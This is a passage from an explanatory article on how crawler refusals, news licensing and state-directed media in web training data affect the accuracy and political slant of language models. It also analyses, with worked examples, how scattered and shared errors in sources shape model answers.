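They started with FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages chosen for educational value, and prepared three versions:

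1. The full corpus.
2. The permitted corpus, without websites that refused the AI crawlers on the researchers' list in January 2025. It has 8 per cent fewer tokens.
3. The news-free corpus, which also leaves out the 1,158 news publishers. This removes about another 4 per cent.

They trained a separate model with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from each of the three versions. Each version was large enough that no model had to repeat any text. This avoids a weakness of the Norwegian experiment, in which the base model went through its smaller corpus four times.

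The websites that lost the most pages mainly covered news, science and health. The permitted corpus had a smaller share of news articles and a larger share of personal blogs, so the text shifted somewhat from edited to unedited writing. But the removed websites also included Stack Exchange, where volunteers answer each other's questions without an editor, so blocking crawlers doesn't show that anyone checks a website's text. Comparing the permitted and news-free models is a better test of edited text, because their training data differs only by the news publishers' text.

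### General knowledge

Fan and colleagues gave the models ten standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and language. In one of them, Winogrande, the model has to choose which of two people or things a sentence refers to.

| Training text | Average of ten tests | Winogrande | Average without Winogrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full corpus | 42.5 | 52.2 | 41.4 |
| Permitted corpus | 42.8 | 57.5 | 41.1 |
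| News-free corpus | 42.6 | 55.2 | 41.4 |

The published average for the news-free model seems to contain a small mistake. Its ten scores average 42.75, the same as the permitted model's.

The differences between the averages are too small to show which corpus is better. Removing websites that refuse crawlers raised the Winogrande score by 5.3 points, although there is no obvious reason why training on less news and science should help a model work out what a pronoun refers to. That change alone moves the average of the ten tests by 0.53 points, which is more than the gap between the best and worst models. Fan and colleagues trained only one model on each corpus, so they couldn't measure how much scores vary between runs on the same text.

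The ten tests do give a rough idea of how large an effect the experiment could have missed. Removing the news publishers changed individual scores by between −2.3 and +2.3 points, with an average change of zero. The standard deviation of these changes is 1.31 points, so the 95 per cent margin on the average is:

2.26 × 1.31 ÷ √10 = about 0.9 points either way

This treats the tests as independent, which is only roughly true. In the Norwegian experiment, adding newspapers raised the average score by 6.37 per cent, which would be about 2.7 points here. The Swiss experiment would probably have detected a loss of that size. The two results can both be right, because the Norwegian models were tested on summarising news and writing headlines, and the Swiss ones weren't.

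Some of the tests were too hard for such small models. CommonsenseQA offers five answers to each question, so guessing scores 20 per cent, and the three models scored between 20.2 and 20.8. OpenBookQA offers four, so guessing scores 25 per cent, and the models scored between 25.4 and 27.4. Removing useful text can't lower a score much if it is already near chance. None of the ten tests is about popular misconceptions.

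### Altered claims

The Pinocchio benchmark comes closer to testing truthfulness. It has six groups of factual questions:

- facts that change over time, taken from edits to Wikipedia
- structured facts, taken from tables, lists and databases
- facts that require combining several pieces of information
- claims that someone has altered to deceive a language model
- claims about public health and science
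- political claims checked by PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation

The model trained on the full corpus did noticeably better than the permitted model on structured facts and altered claims. Fan and colleagues think that science and medical websites supply many of the tables and lists, and that newspaper articles help a model resist altered claims.

The second suggestion supports the case for edited text, but the comparison doesn't show that it's correct. The permitted corpus lacks newspapers, science and medical websites, and forums, and any of these could have helped the model reject false claims. If newspapers were responsible, removing another 1,158 publishers should have made the model even worse at spotting altered claims. Fan and colleagues discuss that model's results only for changing facts and political claims, where they expected newspapers to matter most, and its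 scores on these didn't drop.

The result for political claims is evidence against a large benefit from newspapers, because judging such claims requires a model to tell true statements from false ones. However, government websites and Wikipedia also cover many of PolitiFact's subjects, such as taxes and crime, so a model can learn the facts without newspapers.

### Putting news and medical text back

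Fan and colleagues also tested whether adding the removed text late in pretraining helps. Near the end, developers usually lower the learning rate, which controls how much each batch of text changes the model. The researchers took the permitted model after 90 billion tokens and trained copies of it on another 10 billion. One copy continued with permitted text only, while the others also received news, medical, or maths and science pages from websites that refuse crawlers. They repeated this with a model already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens, training each copy on another 100 billion.

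The table shows the scores without and with the added text.

| Added text | Test | After 100 billion tokens in all | After 1.7 trillion tokens in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | Questions from Reuters articles | 52.9 → 52.5 | 65.1 → 64.6 |
| News | Facts that change over time | 53.0 → 54.2 | 52.8 → 54.1 |
| Medical | PubMedQA, on biomedical research | 57.4 → 57.0 | 61.4 → 63.0 |
| Medical | Health and science claims | 41.5 → 42.1 | 44.5 → 46.9 |

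Fan and colleagues report that only medical text had a consistent effect. At 1.7 trillion tokens, it raised the PubMedQA score by 1.6 points and the score on health and science claims by 2.4. The copies trained without medical text scored between 61.2 and 61.6 on PubMedQA, clearly below the 63.0 reached with it. On the health and science claims, they ranged from 44.5 to 45.6, so the 2.4-point gain is less certain than it looks. The researchers also found that adding the removed text made less difference to the overall Pinocchio score after the longer training.

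Adding news raised the score on facts that change by more than a point in both runs. But in the shorter run, medical text raised it slightly more, to 54.3, so the gain from news may be due to chance. Adding news slightly lowered the score on questions drawn from Reuters articles, where it should have helped directly.

The experiment may have added too little news to test its value. The news pages came from ten websites, including the BBC and *The New York Times*, and contained about 1 billion tokens, compared with about 10 billion in the medical pages. Fan and colleagues added each kind of text in its natural proportion to a permitted corpus of 4.5 trillion tokens. If they spread it evenly, news made up about 0.02 per cent of the text, or roughly 22 million of the last 100 billion tokens, compared with about 220 million for medical text.

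The medical gain may have occurred because reviewers had checked the nine medical websites' pages, or because those pages covered medicine in more detail than the rest of the corpus. The sites included WebMD, Healthline and two publishers of research journals, BioMed Central and the JAMA Network. PubMedQA draws its questions from biomedical research, so the journals also trained the model on similar writing. To separate these explanations, someone would have to add the same amount of unchecked medical text to another copy.

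### Copies on other websites

Fan and colleagues suggest that removing the news publishers had little effect because other websites republish their articles or report the same facts. They looked for copies by searching both the full and the permitted corpus for 50-word passages that also appear on three of the removed websites.

| Website | Documents with a matching passage, full corpus | Permitted corpus |
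|---|---|---|
| *The New York Times* | 0.354% | 0.267% |
| Medical Xpress | 0.702% | 0.637% |
| Stack Exchange | 0.539% | 0.348% |

Removing *The New York Times* website and the other websites that refuse crawlers lowered the share of documents with a matching passage by only a quarter. Copies remained on other websites. A blog had reprinted an article about a quantum computing laboratory, and the entertainment website UNILAD had quoted a passage from an opinion piece on nature conservation. An Associated Press report on the first pneumonia cases in Wuhan appeared on Medical Xpress and on the website of a religious newspaper.

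Matching passages are only indirect evidence that facts survive. Some matches have nothing to do with republication. For example, a page of Edgar Allan Poe quotations counted as a match because a Stack Exchange user had quoted "The Raven". The search also misses articles that report the same facts in different words, which are probably more common than copies. Finally, the search covered the permitted corpus, not the one without 1,158 news publishers, where fewer copies may remain.

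The researchers tested for lost facts more directly with 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on *New York Times* articles. Guessing would score 25 per cent. The model trained on the full corpus scored 28.9 per cent, the permitted model 27.5 and the news-free model 27.3. Fan and colleagues conclude that removing the articles loses some specific knowledge. But with 1,000 questions, each score has a margin of about 2.8 points either way, so the 1.6-point drop from the full model to the news-free one could be chance. OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o answered 89.8 per cent correctly without being given the articles. The small models all scored so close to guessing that the test could hardly detect a loss of knowledge.

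Because other websites republish news articles, the news-free model still learned from some edited journalism. An editor at *The New York Times* checked the quantum computing article, even if a model's copy comes from somebody's blog. The news-free model also learned from edited books and reference works quoted online. Its results suggest that a developer can do without the publishers' own websites, but they don't show that editing makes no difference. Republication preserves mistakes too, so if an Associated Press report contains an error, removing one newspaper's website leaves the error on all the others that carried the report.

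The choice of corpus also made the experiment less likely to find a difference. The filter that produced FineWeb-Edu favours pages that resemble teaching material, so it had probably removed much ordinary news before the experiment began. Small models also memorise less than large ones, as Fan and colleagues acknowledge, so a larger model might lose more when news is removed from its training data.

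The researchers also did not measure calibration, so removing newspapers could have made the models more or less overconfident without changing any of the published results.

### Reliable outlets refuse more often

The effect of refusals on accuracy also depends on which outlets refuse. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, checked the robots.txt files of 3,668 news outlets for rules against GPTBot, the crawler that collects training text for OpenAI. Among outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check rated high for factual reporting, 55.4 per cent had such rules, compared with 8.4 per cent of those rated mixed and 3.7 per cent of those rated low.

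*Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) found a similar gap using the same ratings. Among websites with a robots.txt file, 60.0 per cent of reputable ones refused at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1 per cent of misinformation websites. The reputable websites named 15.5 AI crawlers on average and the misinformation websites fewer than one. In September 2023, only 23 per cent of the reputable websites had refused any.

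Popularity may explain part of the gap. Reputable outlets tend to have more visitors, and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that popular websites of all kinds refuse crawlers more often. Whatever the cause, the news that remains available comes from less reliable outlets on average.

Suppose outlets with a high rating publish 900 articles and outlets with a low rating publish 100. If a crawler obeys every refusal, and each outlet publishes the same amount, it can collect:

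| | High-rated outlets | Low-rated outlets | Low-rated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles published | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| Articles GPTBot may collect | 401 | 96 | 19% |

The low-rated share almost doubles even though no outlet has changed what it publishes. Refusals multiply the ratio of high-rated to low-rated articles by (1 − 0.554) ÷ (1 − 0.037), or 0.46, whatever the starting mix.

The effect on accuracy is smaller, because most claims are true in both groups. If 2 per cent of claims are false in high-rated outlets and 10 per cent in low-rated ones, the refusals raise the false share of collectable claims from 2.8 to 3.5 per cent. But where the two groups disagree, the refusals can reverse which answer is more common. Suppose 80 articles in high-rated outlets say coughing can't stop a heart attack and 40 in low-rated outlets say it can. After the refusals, the crawler can collect 36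 of the true articles and 39 of the false ones. A model that learned only from these articles and always gave its most probable answer would switch from the true answer to the false one.

Real training text changes less than in this example, which leaves out copies on other websites and all text that isn't news. The example also removes all refused articles, but in practice older ones stay in Common Crawl.

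Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found a decline in reliable news between the 2020 and 2025 releases of FineWeb, the larger collection from which FineWeb-Edu comes. The share of tokens from highly rated outlets fell from 0.46 to 0.26 per cent. They don't claim that refusals caused this, and the starting share was already tiny. But the share of text with an educational-value score high enough for FineWeb-Edu rose from an average of 8.3 per cent before 2022 to 9.7 per cent since then, so a developer who watched only that score would think the text had improved.

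The Swiss experiment used refusals from January 2025, and more websites have refused since. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti sampled pages that FineWeb-Edu had collected before 2024 from the million most popular websites. By August 2025, more than 20 per cent of the sample's tokens came from pages that Common Crawl's crawler could no longer visit. Fan and colleagues removed 8 per cent using a different sample and different rules, but repeating their experiment now would probably remove considerably more text.

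### Blocking and licensing in 2026

Most large news publishers were blocking training crawlers by early 2026, according to Press Gazette's *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training*. In February 2024, 61 of 106 large British and American news websites were blocking at least one AI crawler. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that news outlets were more likely to block GPTBot than ChatGPT-User, the crawler that fetches pages to answer a user's request. Some publishers seem to want to appear in a chatbot's answers without supplying text to train it.

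Publishers that block crawlers may lose readers. Zhao and Berman (2026), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, compared publishers that had started blocking with those that hadn't. Weekly visits fell by about 7 per cent in the six weeks after a publisher started blocking. Crawlers could have made some of the lost visits, but a panel of human readers showed a similar, though less certain, decline. Some publishers stopped blocking in 2024.

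Other publishers have become stricter about crawlers. In May 2026 Dow Jones, which publishes *The Wall Street Journal*, began refusing all crawlers except those on an approved list (Deck, 2026, *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots*). About 2 per cent of 1,000 leading English-language publishers' websites, including that of Reuters, now refuse crawlers by default.

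*The Wall Street Journal* allows more than 60 crawlers, including three from OpenAI, which has a licensing deal worth over $250 million with the newspaper's parent company, News Corp. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that *The Times*, *Le Monde*, *The Washington Post* and *Bild* also allowed OpenAI's crawlers while refusing others. A company with licences can therefore train on edited news that a university team cannot collect. The 55.4 per cent figure covers only what OpenAI's crawler is allowed to collect from high-rated outlets, and excludes any archives that publishers can deliver directly under a licence.

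A robots.txt file is only a request, and Deck reports that some AI companies have ignored it, citing the search company Perplexity's use of disguised crawlers. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite two 2025 studies in which the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed robots.txt files. Publishers can also block crawlers by technical means. Cloudflare (2025), a company that handles traffic for many websites, announced that it would block AI crawlers by default unless they had permission.

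Publishers will soon be able to refuse AI training with less work. They now have to name each crawler they want to keep out, and a company that tracks AI-related bots lists more than 2,000. Kelley's *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal* proposes a single robots.txt rule that covers AI training by any company. Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in October 2026 that they would support the rule, and all four have promised to do so by 2027 (Cooper 2026, *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*). It isn't an official internet standard, though Cooper thinks adoption by these companies could make it one in practice. OpenAI will also keep its existing controls for individual crawlers, according to its *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*.

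A simpler rule for refusing crawlers could lead small publishers that never kept a list of them to opt out, which would bring the web closer to the news-free corpus. But a publisher's refusal covers only its own website. If a blog reprints a newspaper article and admits crawlers, the copy can still enter the training text. Euronews' *Why news publishers are blocking AI from accessing internet archives* (2026) reports that publishers are also keeping AI companies out of archives that store old copies of their pages.

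## State-directed news in training data

Many independent publishers now block crawlers or charge readers, while state-owned outlets often leave their articles free to read and open to crawlers. Editors check these articles too, but those editors answer to a government. In China, the Communist Party's Publicity Department scripts some news articles and directs newspapers to print them.

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026) traces state-directed news from training data to the answers of commercial chatbots in six studies. The researchers use the term "state-coordinated media" for news that a government has scripted or selected, whichever outlet publishes it. Much of this news may be accurate. For example, an article about a party meeting can get the date and the decisions right. The researchers didn't measure how much of the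 news was false.

They gathered about 531,000 articles that ran in commercial as well as party newspapers from 2012 to 2022 and that earlier research had traced to government scripts. They added about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

### Copies on unrelated websites

The researchers searched for this text in CulturaX, a public training collection that was made from Common Crawl and has 189 million documents in Chinese. For each document, a program measured how many five-word sequences it shared with a state-coordinated article and scored the pair's similarity from 0 to 1. A score of at least 0.2 counted as a match. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One thought that copying explained the overlap in 86 per cent of them, and the other in 95 per cent.

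About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 per cent. Pages about football or the weather matched at roughly that rate. Among pages that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the rate was 3 to 24 per cent, depending on the keyword. A model learns about the party's Central Committee mostly from pages that mention it, so the overall figure understates how much state text shapes answers on such subjects.

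Waight and colleagues also report that the matching documents outnumber those from Chinese-language Wikipedia by 41 to one. That ratio includes copies of state text on any website, but only includes Wikipedia's text from its own site. In a fairer comparison, they searched for copies of Wikipedia's text in the same way and found that state text was about 12 times as common.

Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from websites on the researchers' list of government and news sites, so a developer who blocked every site on the list would still have kept almost nine in ten of the documents. The list is incomplete, so the true share from government and news sites may be higher. The ten websites with the most matches included those of a biotechnology company and a machinery manufacturer, as well as a site for reading fiction. Most of the documents shared passages with state articles rather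 than reprinting them in full, and these passages were often stock official phrases that had spread across the Chinese web.

### Phrases that commercial models remember

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training text, so the researchers looked for signs that the companies' models had memorised state-coordinated news. They picked 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were typical of such news and about as many that were common elsewhere on the Chinese web. They gave five models the first ten words of each phrase and compared their continuations with the real endings.

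The models completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the ordinary phrases. A continuation counted if turning it into the real ending meant changing less than 40 per cent of the characters. Lowering this limit to 20 per cent cut the rates by about half.

A model might also complete an official slogan correctly because only one ending makes sense. To test this, the researchers calculated the entropy of each opening, a measure of how hard its ending is to guess:

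*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of cases in which the opening is followed by continuation *i*. *H* is 0 if the opening always continues the same way. The median *H* was 0.84 for state phrases and 0.002 for ordinary ones, so the state phrases were harder to guess. Memorisation is therefore the better explanation, although a model could have learned a phrase from a foreign newspaper that quoted it.

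### Adding scripted news to Llama 2

Finding state text in training data doesn't show that it changes a model's answers. To test that, Waight and colleagues used Llama 2 13B, a model from Meta with 13 billion parameters that had learned from very little Chinese text. The experiment had four steps:

1. They prepared three sets of Chinese text: scripted news, other news from state-controlled newspapers, and ordinary web pages from CulturaX that didn't match any state-coordinated article. The two sets of news had similar subjects, dates and lengths.
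2. They gave a separate copy of the model continued pretraining (more next-token prediction on a chosen body of text) on each set. They saved a version after every 6,400 examples, up to 64,000.
3. They trained every version, and the original model, on the same 6,706 instructions and answers, mostly in English.
4. They asked each version 144 questions about China in Chinese. GPT-4o judged whether the answer was more favourable to China than the original model's.

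If the added text had no effect, the new answers would be more favourable about half the time. After only 6,400 examples of scripted news, they were more favourable almost 80 per cent of the time. With 144 questions, the margin of error is about 6.5 percentage points, so chance can't explain the result. The other two sets also made the answers more favourable, but by less.

The comparison between the two sets of news is the most informative one for editorial gatekeeping. State-controlled editors had handled both sets, which covered similar events, but the government-scripted articles had a larger effect on the model. The sets were matched only by broad categories such as local politics, so some differences in subject remained.

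The effect also appeared in other languages. It was strongest in those that share many characters with simplified Chinese, such as traditional Chinese and Japanese, and weaker in English. The researchers got similar results with a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B.

### Favourable answers and false ones

A favourable answer can be true. If the original model had wrongly said that China holds no local elections, a correct answer might count as more favourable. Many of the questions have no factual answer. For example, 45 of them are about five Chinese leaders, including one on whether Mao Zedong was a great leader.

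The researchers published a few of the answers in full, translated from Chinese. Two of the questions can be checked against the facts.

| Text added to Llama 2 | Is China an autocracy? | Are Chinese local elections fair and just? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes, power is concentrated in the central government | To a certain extent |
| Scripted news | No, it is a democratic country | Yes, and the government punishes misconduct |
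| Other state-controlled news | No, it is a hybrid with separation of party and government | Yes, but candidates need government approval |
| Ordinary web pages | Yes, led by the Communist Party | Yes, under a multi-party system |

The scripted-news model's answer on autocracy is false by any ordinary definition, because Chinese voters can't remove the Communist Party from power. The model trained on other state-controlled news also produced a false answer, which was that China is not an autocracy and that its party and government are separate. On this question, answers were less accurate when the state had more control over the added text.

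The answers on elections don't follow that pattern. The model trained on ordinary web pages claimed that China has a multi-party system. China does have other legal parties, but they accept the Communist Party's leadership and don't compete with it for power. The model trained on unscripted state-controlled news called the elections fair, but it was the only one to mention that the government has to approve candidates.

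The researchers chose these single answers as illustrations. The 80 per cent figure measures a change in tone, and they didn't count how many of the 144 answers were false. The experiment gives clear evidence that state-directed text can slant a model, and a few examples of the slant producing falsehoods.

### How far the experiment resembles real training

The models were trained on the scripted news last, and text from late in training tends to affect a model more. Waight and colleagues therefore describe their result as a plausible mechanism and say they don't know how closely it matches the training of commercial models.

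The added text was also not mixed with other text. It totaled at most 3.3 million tokens, since each of the 6,400 examples had at most 512. The Swiss researchers also added news near the end of training, but they diluted it heavily with other text, and it had little effect. The two experiments measured different things, but dilution may limit how much a small amount of text can change a commercial model.

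The added news had a weaker effect when the researchers translated the post-training instructions and answers into Chinese. Even this post-training was much lighter than a commercial developer would use.

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that political slant survives fuller post-training. The study compared the positions that documents take on eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare, with the positions of models trained on them. The correlation was 0.88, and it was already present in most base models and persisted through later stages. But the post-training data leaned the same way, so the slant may have lasted because post-training reinforced it. For one model, OLMo 3, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 1.8 to one in the main pretraining data and by 6.3 to one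 in the sample instructions and answers.

### Asking the same question in Chinese and English

If state text influences commercial models, they should be more favourable to China when asked in Chinese, because they then draw more on Chinese training text. The researchers put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages and translated the answers to hide which language each came from. Nine research assistants chose the answer more favourable to the country, leader or institution in question. They chose the answer to the Chinese-language question 75.3 per cent of the time when it was about China, and 52.8 per cent of the time, close to chance, when it was about another country.

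Results varied by question around that average. In the supplement, the Chinese answer was clearly more favourable on some questions about other countries and clearly less favourable on others. In a larger test with language models as judges, answers in Chinese also tended to favour Russia and North Korea, but not Britain or the United States.

On China itself, the judges preferred the Chinese answers of all four models tested:

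| Model | Chinese answer more favourable to China |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 88.2% |

The more capable model from each company showed the larger gap. This resembles the early TruthfulQA results, in which larger models repeated more misconceptions, although the judges in this study rated tone, not accuracy.

The researchers repeated the test with 952 questions about Xi or the Communist Party that people had asked ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer websites. All four models again favoured China more in Chinese, so the gap doesn't depend on questions that researchers wrote.

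### Press freedom in 37 countries

The last study tested whether the pattern holds beyond China. The researchers chose 37 countries, such as Vietnam, Turkmenistan and Norway, that are each home to at least 70 per cent of the speakers of their national language. They asked the same four models about each country's government, institutions and leaders, in English and in the national language. They then compared the difference between the answers in the two languages with the country's score on the World Press Freedom Index.

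For countries with less press freedom, answers in the national language were more favourable than those in English. For the countries with the most press freedom, answers in the national language were about as favourable or slightly less so. The researchers generally didn't find this pattern when they asked about the United States or China in the same languages, so it isn't just that models write more positively in a language such as Vietnamese.

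Companies had retired these models by the time the paper appeared. The researchers repeated the study with newer models and report the same pattern for GPT-5.5 in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*. The new version leaves out any question that a model refused to answer. According to the *Cross-National Audit* page on the project's website, this removed 2.5 per cent of the questions for GPT-5.5 and 33.6 per cent for the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. If DeepSeek refused the most sensitive questions, its results cover only the less sensitive ones.

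### Other explanations

Waight and colleagues acknowledge that each study has other possible explanations, some of them harmless, but argue that state control of the media best explains all six together. People may write more warmly about their own country even without government direction. The Llama experiment partly supports this, since ordinary Chinese web pages also made the model more favourable to China. But warmth doesn't explain why scripted news had a larger effect than other Chinese news, or why answers in Norwegian or Danish weren't more favourable to Norway or Denmark.

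The state also influences ordinary Chinese web pages. Censors remove criticism, so the remaining pages are more favourable to the government than they would be without censorship. A government can therefore slant a model's answers without writing any of its training data, just as editors can change which answer is more common by suppressing a story.

The comparison between countries shows only a correlation. Press freedom tends to go with wealth and democracy, and 37 countries are too few to separate their effects with confidence. Some languages of countries without a free press, such as Turkmen, also have little text online, which could affect answer quality. But Icelandic and Estonian are small languages in countries with a free press, so scarcity of text can't easily explain the whole pattern.

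The blog flyingpenguin objected that the paper's criteria apply just as well to American national myths in English-language sources. This is a fair criticism of using English as the standard. The researchers got broadly the same pattern across countries when they compared the national language with Spanish or Chinese instead, so the use of English doesn't explain it. But comparing the tone of two answers can't show that either is accurate.

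### Whether chatbots repeat the falsehoods

Hendrix (2026) went further than the paper's evidence in the commentary *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*, concluding that readers should "expect your chatbot to parrot propaganda". Researchers have tested this conclusion more directly by asking chatbots about specific false or disputed claims.

*Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) found that leading chatbots repeat Kremlin propaganda much less often than earlier studies suggested. When the chatbots did give the Kremlin's view, they questioned it more than half the time. Greene and Shapiro think the earlier studies exaggerated the problem mainly because they used too few questions. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that when National Public Radio and NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites,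 asked chatbots about false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, the chatbots mostly debunked them.

The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) found the opposite on subjects that mainstream news outlets barely cover. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each gave 128 answers, and each repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned websites in about 70 per cent of them. The choice of subjects probably explains much of the disagreement. A model can draw on thousands of articles that debunk a famous false claim, but it may have only the propagandist's version of an obscure one.

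All these tests used finished chatbots, and the models GDI tested searched the web before answering. The tests therefore measure what users see, but can't separate the effect of pretraining text from that of post-training or search results.

### State media in 114 languages

State media from countries other than China also ends up in training data. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) found 118 million state media articles in 114 languages in FineWeb and its multilingual companion, FineWeb-2. They released the articles as a dataset in October 2026. About half are repeats from different crawls, and removing them would leave 58 million.

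They use "state media" broadly to include both public broadcasters with editorial independence, such as the BBC, and outlets whose content a government controls, such as Russia's RT. They took the labels from the State Media Monitor database and didn't judge whether any outlet was accurate.

In English, controlled outlets' share of state media pages rose from 39 per cent in 2013 to 93 per cent in 2025. Over the same period, state media of all kinds fell from 0.36 to 0.19 per cent of all pages. Multiplying these figures gives each group's share of the whole collection:

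| | 2013 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled outlets | 0.14% | 0.18% |
| Independent outlets | 0.22% | 0.01% |

The controlled outlets' share grew only slightly, while the independent outlets almost disappeared. Li and colleagues attribute the sharp change since late 2024 to publishers beginning to refuse crawlers, which is consistent with the robots.txt surveys. The labels slightly exaggerate the trend because they describe each outlet's status in 2025. The American agency that runs Voice of America, for example, counted as independent until that year. With labels from 2022, the rise is from 33 to 82 per cent.

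State media matter more in languages with little other text online.

| Language | Pages from state media | Share of these from controlled outlets | Controlled outlets' share of all pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% | 10.4% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% | 6.7% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% | 5.8% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% | 4.4% |
| Scottish Gaelic | 6.4% | 0% | 0% |

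State media makes up a similar share of the training text in Scottish Gaelic and Khmer, but the Gaelic share comes from a broadcaster that decides its own coverage. Both kinds of outlet have editors, so knowing that text was edited tells a developer little unless they also know whom the editors answer to.

Li and colleagues found that 0.2 per cent of Chinese pages came from state media outlets' own websites. Waight and colleagues looked for copies of state-coordinated articles on any website, and found matches in 1.64 per cent of the Chinese pages in CulturaX. Only 12 per cent of those matches were on known government and news websites, and counting them alone would reduce the figure to 0.2 per cent as well. The two teams used different collections and lists of websites, so the exact agreement is partly luck, but it suggests that counting pages by website misses most of the state text.

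Li and colleagues also gave models state media articles to use in answering questions about disputed territories. This lowered agreement with Wikipedia in 8 of 16 tests and raised it in 2. The researchers describe the result as a loss of factuality, but they judged truth only against Wikipedia, and some of these disputes have no settled answer. The experiment tested how models use articles supplied with a question, not what they learn from such articles in training.

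### Removing Russian propaganda from TildeOpen

Some developers try to keep state propaganda out of their training text. Tilde, a Latvian language technology company, did so for TildeOpen, a 30-billion-parameter model for 34 European languages. Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) write in *TildeOpen LLM* that they did this because Russian state-controlled media spread falsehoods on the public web, which then reach AI systems.

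They first blocked websites linked to propaganda and disinformation, using lists such as the one kept by Latvia's media regulator. They still found strong anti-Western sentiment and propaganda against Ukraine in the remaining Russian text, which fits the Chinese evidence that most copies of state text are on other websites. They then used a program to sort the Russian documents into 200 groups by the words they contained. They deleted the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects, which removed about 5 per cent of the Russian documents.

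Deleting whole subjects removes accurate text along with propaganda. Suppose that, after websites are blocked, 40 Russian passages give a false account of an event in the war and 30 give a true one. Deleting 90 per cent of all passages about the war leaves 4 false and 3 true. The false account is still more common in Russian, although text in the model's other languages now has more influence.

This filtering is itself a form of gatekeeping, with the same weaknesses as other forms. Tilde's developers decided which subjects the model should learn about from Russian text, and they didn't check each deleted document for accuracy. The filter would delete a Russian journalist's report on war crimes along with the army's denial. Deleting text on LGBT subjects removes hostile propaganda, but also what gay Russians have written about their own lives, which the Russian government already censors.

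The developers can reasonably answer that anyone who trains a model has to choose text somehow, and that filtering nothing gives the most influence to whoever publishes the most. They also disclosed what they removed and why, so others can judge the choice. The loss is limited because the model can still learn about the war from Ukrainian, Polish or English text.

Greene and Shapiro's results weaken the case for such a broad filter, at least for leading chatbots, which seem to handle Russian propaganda better than many people feared. But TildeOpen is a base model, so it lacks the post-training that may help those chatbots respond critically to a claim. GDI suggests a narrower filter that excludes websites run by hostile governments, based on a regularly updated list. This would keep independent writing in Russian but miss copies of the excluded material on other websites.

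Bergmanis and colleagues didn't train a version without the filter. They tested the base model on grammar, reading comprehension and exam questions, which don't measure whether it repeats fewer of the Kremlin's false claims. The filter could even make some answers worse. A chatbot built on TildeOpen will have learned less from Russian text about the war, so it will have less knowledge to judge what it finds when it searches the web.

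## Scattered errors and shared errors in training text

Scattered errors, such as most newspaper mistakes, differ between documents and follow no common rule. A shared error is one falsehood that many documents repeat, or a set of falsehoods that fit together. Scripted government news can introduce shared errors because it puts the same statements into many documents. Two collections of text with the same number of false statements can affect a model very differently, depending on whether the errors are scattered or shared.

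### Sixty right dates and forty wrong ones

Under frequency matching, a model gives each answer a probability equal to that answer's share of the documents. Suppose 100 documents give the year a bridge opened, and 60 of them have the right year, 1932. The other 40 either give 40 different wrong years or all give 1923.

| | 40 different wrong years | 1923 in all 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of 1932 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
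| Probability of the most common wrong year | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| Most likely answer | Right | Right |
| Answer sampled at random from the probabilities | Right 60% of the time | Right 60% of the time |

With 60 right documents, the two cases give the same results under both methods. They separate when the person running the model chooses something in between. A setting called temperature, *τ*, raises each probability to the power 1/*τ* and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities alone, and one close to 0 almost always gives the most likely answer. At 0.5, each probability is squared:

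- 40 different wrong years: 0.6² ÷ (0.6² + 40 × 0.01²) = 98.9% right
- one wrong year: 0.6² ÷ (0.6² + 0.4²) = 69.2% right

*Transcendence* (2024) compares low-temperature sampling to a majority vote among the people who produced the training data. If forty people give the same wrong year for an event, that year gets forty votes, but if they each give a different wrong year, each year gets only one.

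Scattered and shared errors also have different effects when most documents are wrong. Suppose 30 of 100 documents give the correct year, 1932. The most likely answer is wrong if the other 70 all give 1923, but right if those 70 each give a different year. With *N* equally common wrong answers, the right one is the most likely as long as its share of the documents is above 1/(*N* + 1), which is 50 per cent for a single wrong answer and 2.4 per cent for 40.

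An editor who cuts the share of wrong documents from 70 to 35 per cent corrects the model's most likely answer if those documents share the same error. If their errors are scattered, the most likely answer was already right and stays the same. When answers are sampled at a temperature of 1, however, every error removed makes a wrong answer less likely in both cases.

Real errors fall between these extremes. People who get the year 1932 wrong write 1923 more often than 1871, and one news agency's mistake can appear in dozens of newspapers.

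### When a model is more accurate than its sources

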